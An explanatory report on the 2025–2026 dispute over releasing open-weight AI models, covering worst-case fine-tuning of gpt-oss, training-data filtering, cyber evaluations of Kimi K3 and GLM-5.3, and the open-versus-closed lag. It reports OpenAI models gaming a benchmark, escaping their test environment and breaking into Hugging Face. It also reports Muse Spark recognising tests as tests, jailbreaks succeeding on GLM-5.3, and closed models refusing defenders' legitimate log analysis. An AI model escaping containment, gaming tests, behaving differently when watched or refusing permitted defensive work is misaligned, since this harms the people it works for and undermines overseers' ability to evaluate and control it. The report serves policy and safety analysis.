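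*Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) said Meta hoped to "open-source future versions" but gave no reason for keeping this one closed. Safety alone is a doubtful explanation, since Meta said in a technical post the same day that the model was "within safe margins" for every severe risk it had measured. But Meta qualified this with "given its deployment context", and the model's protections included guardrails that Meta runs around it, which anyone who downloaded a copy could leave out. The outside evaluator Apollo Research also found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any other model it had seen. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a company can learn less from testing it before an irreversible release.

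### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Zuckerberg's letter did not explain how a company should decide which models are too dangerous to open. Before OpenAI, long a closed developer, released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to measure the danger by retraining the model to be as harmful as possible. Earlier releases had usually come with tests of how often the model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that attackers can retrain an open model. Their tests assumed an attacker with skilled engineers and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

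The team rewarded gpt-oss for answering unsafe requests until it refused almost none, with little loss of general ability. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist material, including laboratory procedures with errors that another OpenAI model had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, they used 264 practice challenges that require the model to break into a program or decode a file.

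They compared the result with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below "High" capability. In biology, High means a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the team's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On outside tests it roughly equalled o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1 with web search. In cybersecurity the extra training hardly helped, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model was below High in both fields, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

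OpenAI's staff were judging their own employer's model, gpt-oss, and they acknowledged that better data or tools might have made it more dangerous. They did not retrain the Chinese models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could be, which would make the marginal risk of gpt-oss even smaller.

Later developers can reuse the method, but the reassuring result applies only to gpt-oss. A month earlier, OpenAI had taken the precaution of treating a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, and *Deep Ignorance* put the usual lag of open models behind closed ones at six to twelve months. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. The cybersecurity result was especially likely to become outdated quickly, because most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time, misusing tools and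 giving up too early, which developers were working to fix for ordinary customers.

### Filtering the training data

OpenAI had also cut several of the biology datasets used to train gpt-oss by about half. This made no clear difference, since gpt-oss did as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that cut. The *Deep Ignorance* team, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, removed much more.

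The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. Software first searched every document for terms linked to biological threats. In the strictest version of the filter, the team discarded any document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, the team used a small language model to check some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the team saw no loss of ability outside biology.

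Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate what a model knows. On the standard test of this knowledge, always picking the longest answer would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a separate test that scored each possible answer without showing the model the others.

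These models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. The estimate of about $200 for such an attack covers only computing, and the attacker also needs suitable text. The team used a ready-made collection of 24,453 documents, part of a project that had cost its makers more than $200,000. Real weapons material might be even harder to assemble, though nobody knows how much an attacker would need.

Filtering failed when the researchers gave the models the missing information. They wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and supplied the relevant abstract with each, and the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking, a kind of training that scrambles a model's processing of dangerous text, stopped the models from using the abstracts this way. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The team pointed out that someone who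 can find the right paper may not need the model's help. That argument is reasonable for a small model that only repeats what it reads, but weaker for one that can combine many papers into a plan.

The experiment shows that a small model can stay ignorant of particular facts under considerable pressure. It did not test whether a much stronger model could work out those facts from the general biology left in its training data. The researchers also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as toxic language or willingness to help with a crime. Cyberattack skills may be harder to filter out than biology, because the skills that gpt-oss lacked also make a model useful for ordinary programming.

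## The dispute over open weights, July to December 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The model came close to the best American ones at a fraction of their cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The Trump administration weighed sanctions on Chinese laboratories suspected of using distillation to copy American models. Forlini (2026) wrote in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that it was also reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. The administration wanted to prevent a crippling cyberattack and keep the American lead.

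British and American government testers had found K3 much weaker at hacking than its general ability suggested. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network that nobody was defending. The strongest American models, with their safeguards switched off, averaged 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards never stopped it from trying.

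### The July letter

On Friday 24 July, Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter asking policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. Nvidia, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies signed that day, and Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

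Much of the letter repeated Meta's economic case for Llama. Businesses and universities could use strong models without training their own, and a company that ran its own copy would not depend on one supplier. The signatories said more about security. They admitted that developers lose control of weights once they are public and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they expected attackers to use advanced AI anyway, so defenders would need comparable models. They also thought it dangerous to rely on a few closed models, which might be hacked or fail in ways outsiders could not detect.

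Willison was surprised by a passage defending distillation. The signatories called it a normal way to improve and evaluate models and asked the government to deal with "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" through narrower rules. They did not address the hard question of how to tell unlawful distillation from the ordinary kind. Meta, one of the signatories, had once barred developers from using Llama for distillation.

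### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an Anthropic post on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open models, and he called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would do little about his main worries, because legitimate businesses are not the most likely to misuse them. He said such a ban would mostly protect American AI companies from competition.

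Amodei worried most that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to win permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Open weights hardly affect that danger, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army. He therefore wanted to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which cannot make enough of its own. He also wanted action against industrial-scale distillation, which takes much less computing than training a model from scratch and so partly makes up for a shortage of chips.

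Amodei also worried about misuse and about models that might themselves behave dangerously. He thought open-weight models could be riskier than closed ones because their use is hard to monitor and they cannot be withdrawn. He proposed mandatory tests, before release, of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Of his three measures, only testing deals directly with the release of weights, but it is also the hardest to enforce, since the US government can require tests of Meta's models but not of Moonshot's. Amodei accepted that testing would have to include China and thought this might be possible for biological weapons, which threaten China too. He did not say what should happen to an open model that failed.

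The two sides disagreed most clearly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories have a reasonable case in software, where both can use the same model to look for the same flaw, and a defender who finds it first can repair it. Amodei feared that biology would be different, because a capable model might help somebody quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute covid vaccines, as an example. If he is right, giving everyone the same model would favour the attacker in biology.

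Amodei claimed only that this was "at least as likely" as the signatories' view, and he wanted tests to settle the question. Tests can show how much a model helps an attacker, but not how quickly a country could make and distribute a vaccine. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues' method for estimating marginal risk treats ease of defence as a separate step.

Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run open models, and Replit, which builds its products on other companies' models, told Forlini that Chinese competition could bring welcome pressure on prices. Anthropic sells access to closed models and was preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Knight had a similar suspicion about closed companies in 2023. Amodei's opposition to a ban counts against that charge,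 though chip controls and limits on distillation would also slow his Chinese competitors.

This explanation doesn't fit OpenAI or Google well, since both sold mostly closed models and signed anyway. Forlini suggested that OpenAI might be more afraid of officials deciding which models a company could offer. In June, the administration had effectively forced two of Anthropic's closed models off the market, citing security. Washington eventually debated banning open models and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

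### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI models trying to cheat on a benchmark escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Axios reported that commercial closed models refused, on security grounds, to help Hugging Face's staff analyse the records of the attack. The staff turned to a Chinese open-weight model instead, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

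OpenAI's failure to contain its models supported the signatories' warning that closed models are not safe just because they are closed, but it did not show that publishing weights is safe. OpenAI could still switch off those models, whereas a developer cannot switch off copies that others have downloaded.

The refusals are better evidence for the open side, because a model on a defender's own computer is available immediately and no outside filter can block the work. A company can make exceptions for defenders who use its closed models, but these have to be in place before an attack. Anthropic had made such an exception that spring, when it gave trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with strong hacking skills. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

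### GLM-5.3

Not all open models shared Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. In August another Chinese company, Z.ai, launched GLM-5.3, which it had specifically trained to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Z.ai's own tests, the model scored 84.5% at finding known flaws, slightly above the 83.8% scored by Anthropic's Mythos 5. It scored much lower than Mythos 5 at building working attacks, 54.4% against 78.0%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

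Z.ai held back the weights, initially for two weeks, to finish safety checks, and meanwhile gave selected security partners access. It argued that small security teams and developers of open source software should have advanced defensive tools too, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Such a delay is a compromise between open and closed release that gives some defenders a head start before the weights come out.

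Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete working attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could. They also tried simple techniques for getting past its safeguards in simulated misuse, which worked between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the abilities available to malicious users, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

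The model's capabilities matter more than the 64% and 100% figures, which describe attempts to talk it into helping. Even if all those attempts had failed, someone with the weights could still have tried fine-tuning. Evidence of the model's capabilities did not come only from Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model twelve days earlier. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

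All of these were controlled tests of what an attacker could do with GLM-5.3. They did not count additional real-world attacks, so they support a warning about marginal risk but do not show how large that risk is. Criminals also try to use closed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described attempts to use Claude for hacking, fraud and biological misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic could detect and disrupt those operations because the requests passed through its own systems, but its report covers only the ones it noticed.

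The GLM-5.3 report also revived the older argument about power. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wanted the United States to build more open models, while Amodei wanted more caution. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reported that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute said the clearest reason for open models was to prevent a mass concentration of power. If her argument and Anthropic's findings are both right, a government would have to decide how much extra risk of attack to accept in exchange for spreading control of AI more widely.

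### Meta returns to open weights

Meta released Muse Glimmer as an open model on 10 August, four months after launching Muse Spark as a closed one. Glimmer has 30 billion weights and would normally need about 55 gigabytes of memory. Meta reduced this to under 20 gigabytes by storing each weight in 4 bits, so the model can run on a personal computer with one graphics card. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), Meta trained Glimmer on data from its closed Muse Spark models and reported that it beat Google and Alibaba models of similar size on half of about two dozen benchmarks.

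Zuckerberg also said Meta would give developers a way to use the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). On 15 October Meta published the weights under the name Muse Spark Open, although his statement could have meant only paid access through an API. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that Muse Spark Open is the same model.

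Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says it can run on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. At 8 bits per weight, the model would take up about 816 gigabytes, which would fit in that memory. Its licence is more restrictive than Glimmer's "permissive" one, since its commercial terms let "many developers", but evidently not all, use it free. Meta had released a stronger model, Muse Wonder, three days earlier, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026), which counts only Glimmer and Spark Open as open models in the series. Meta had kept its promise, but it was no longer releasing the weights of its best model, as it had with Llama 3.1.

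Meta gave the open version extra safety training and said it met the company's thresholds for release. The company promised to publish the full evaluation report later, so outsiders got the weights before they could check all the evidence.

In the essay he published with Glimmer in 2026, Zuckerberg warned that a few people, companies or governments, or "AI itself", might control superintelligence. He wrote that most other laboratories were building AI for institutions, which would give institutions more power over individuals. His 2024 letter had instead stressed the example of Linux and Apple's power over Meta.

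This is hard to reconcile with his earlier answer to misuse. In 2024 he had counted on governments and big companies to keep criminals in check, but two years later he saw the power of large institutions as the danger. He might reasonably want institutions strong enough to stop criminals but too weak to dominate everyone else. Publishing weights does not by itself produce that balance, because large institutions still own most of the computers.

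Zuckerberg also defended distillation more broadly than the July letter had, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Meta had an obvious interest in this, because Chinese companies now led in open models, and a company that is behind gains more from learning from its rivals' outputs than one that is ahead.

### How far open models trail closed ones

To express the gap in months, researchers find when closed models first reached an open model's score. According to Mozilla, the research group Epoch AI found an average gap of about four months on its general index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry calculated for Epoch that GLM-5.3 matched the hacking skills of closed models from six to seven months earlier.

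Mozilla got about 4.4 months in September by measuring the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete about half the time. This length had been doubling every 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long:

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

If closed models improved faster and the length doubled every four months, the same ratio would mean a lag of only 3.2 months, so a shorter lag does not necessarily mean that open models are closer to matching closed ones.

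The estimates also depend on timing. On 1 September the best open model trailed by five points on Epoch's index, compared with an average of eight, and the gap resets with every round of releases, according to Mozilla. The choice of test matters even more, as the results for Amazon's Ergo show. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. It has 1.1 trillion weights and is the first open-weight model Amazon developed itself, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Amazon (2026) published these scores, in per cent, for three open models, including Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, and two closed ones:

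| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Ergo (open) | Muse Spark Open (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, a public test of programming | 77.9 | 74.2 | 56.6 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science, a public test of scientific computing | 35.7 | 21.3 | 1.0 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
| Amazon's private software tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | 28.1 | 85.3 | 80.8 |

The two best open models beat both closed ones on the first test but were far behind on the other two. Amazon kept its private tasks out of Ergo's training data, so they are a better check on whether a model has simply learned to do well on familiar tests, though Amazon chose the tasks and was comparing its own product. Meta's description of Muse Spark Open as the most capable American open-weight model had become outdated in less than seven weeks.

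A lag of four to seven months helps defenders who can act within that time, and NTIA's 2024 plan relied on such a lag. Software companies can fix many flaws in a few months, especially if they get early access to the closed model that finds them. But Amodei estimates that a few months would be far too short to defend against a new virus.
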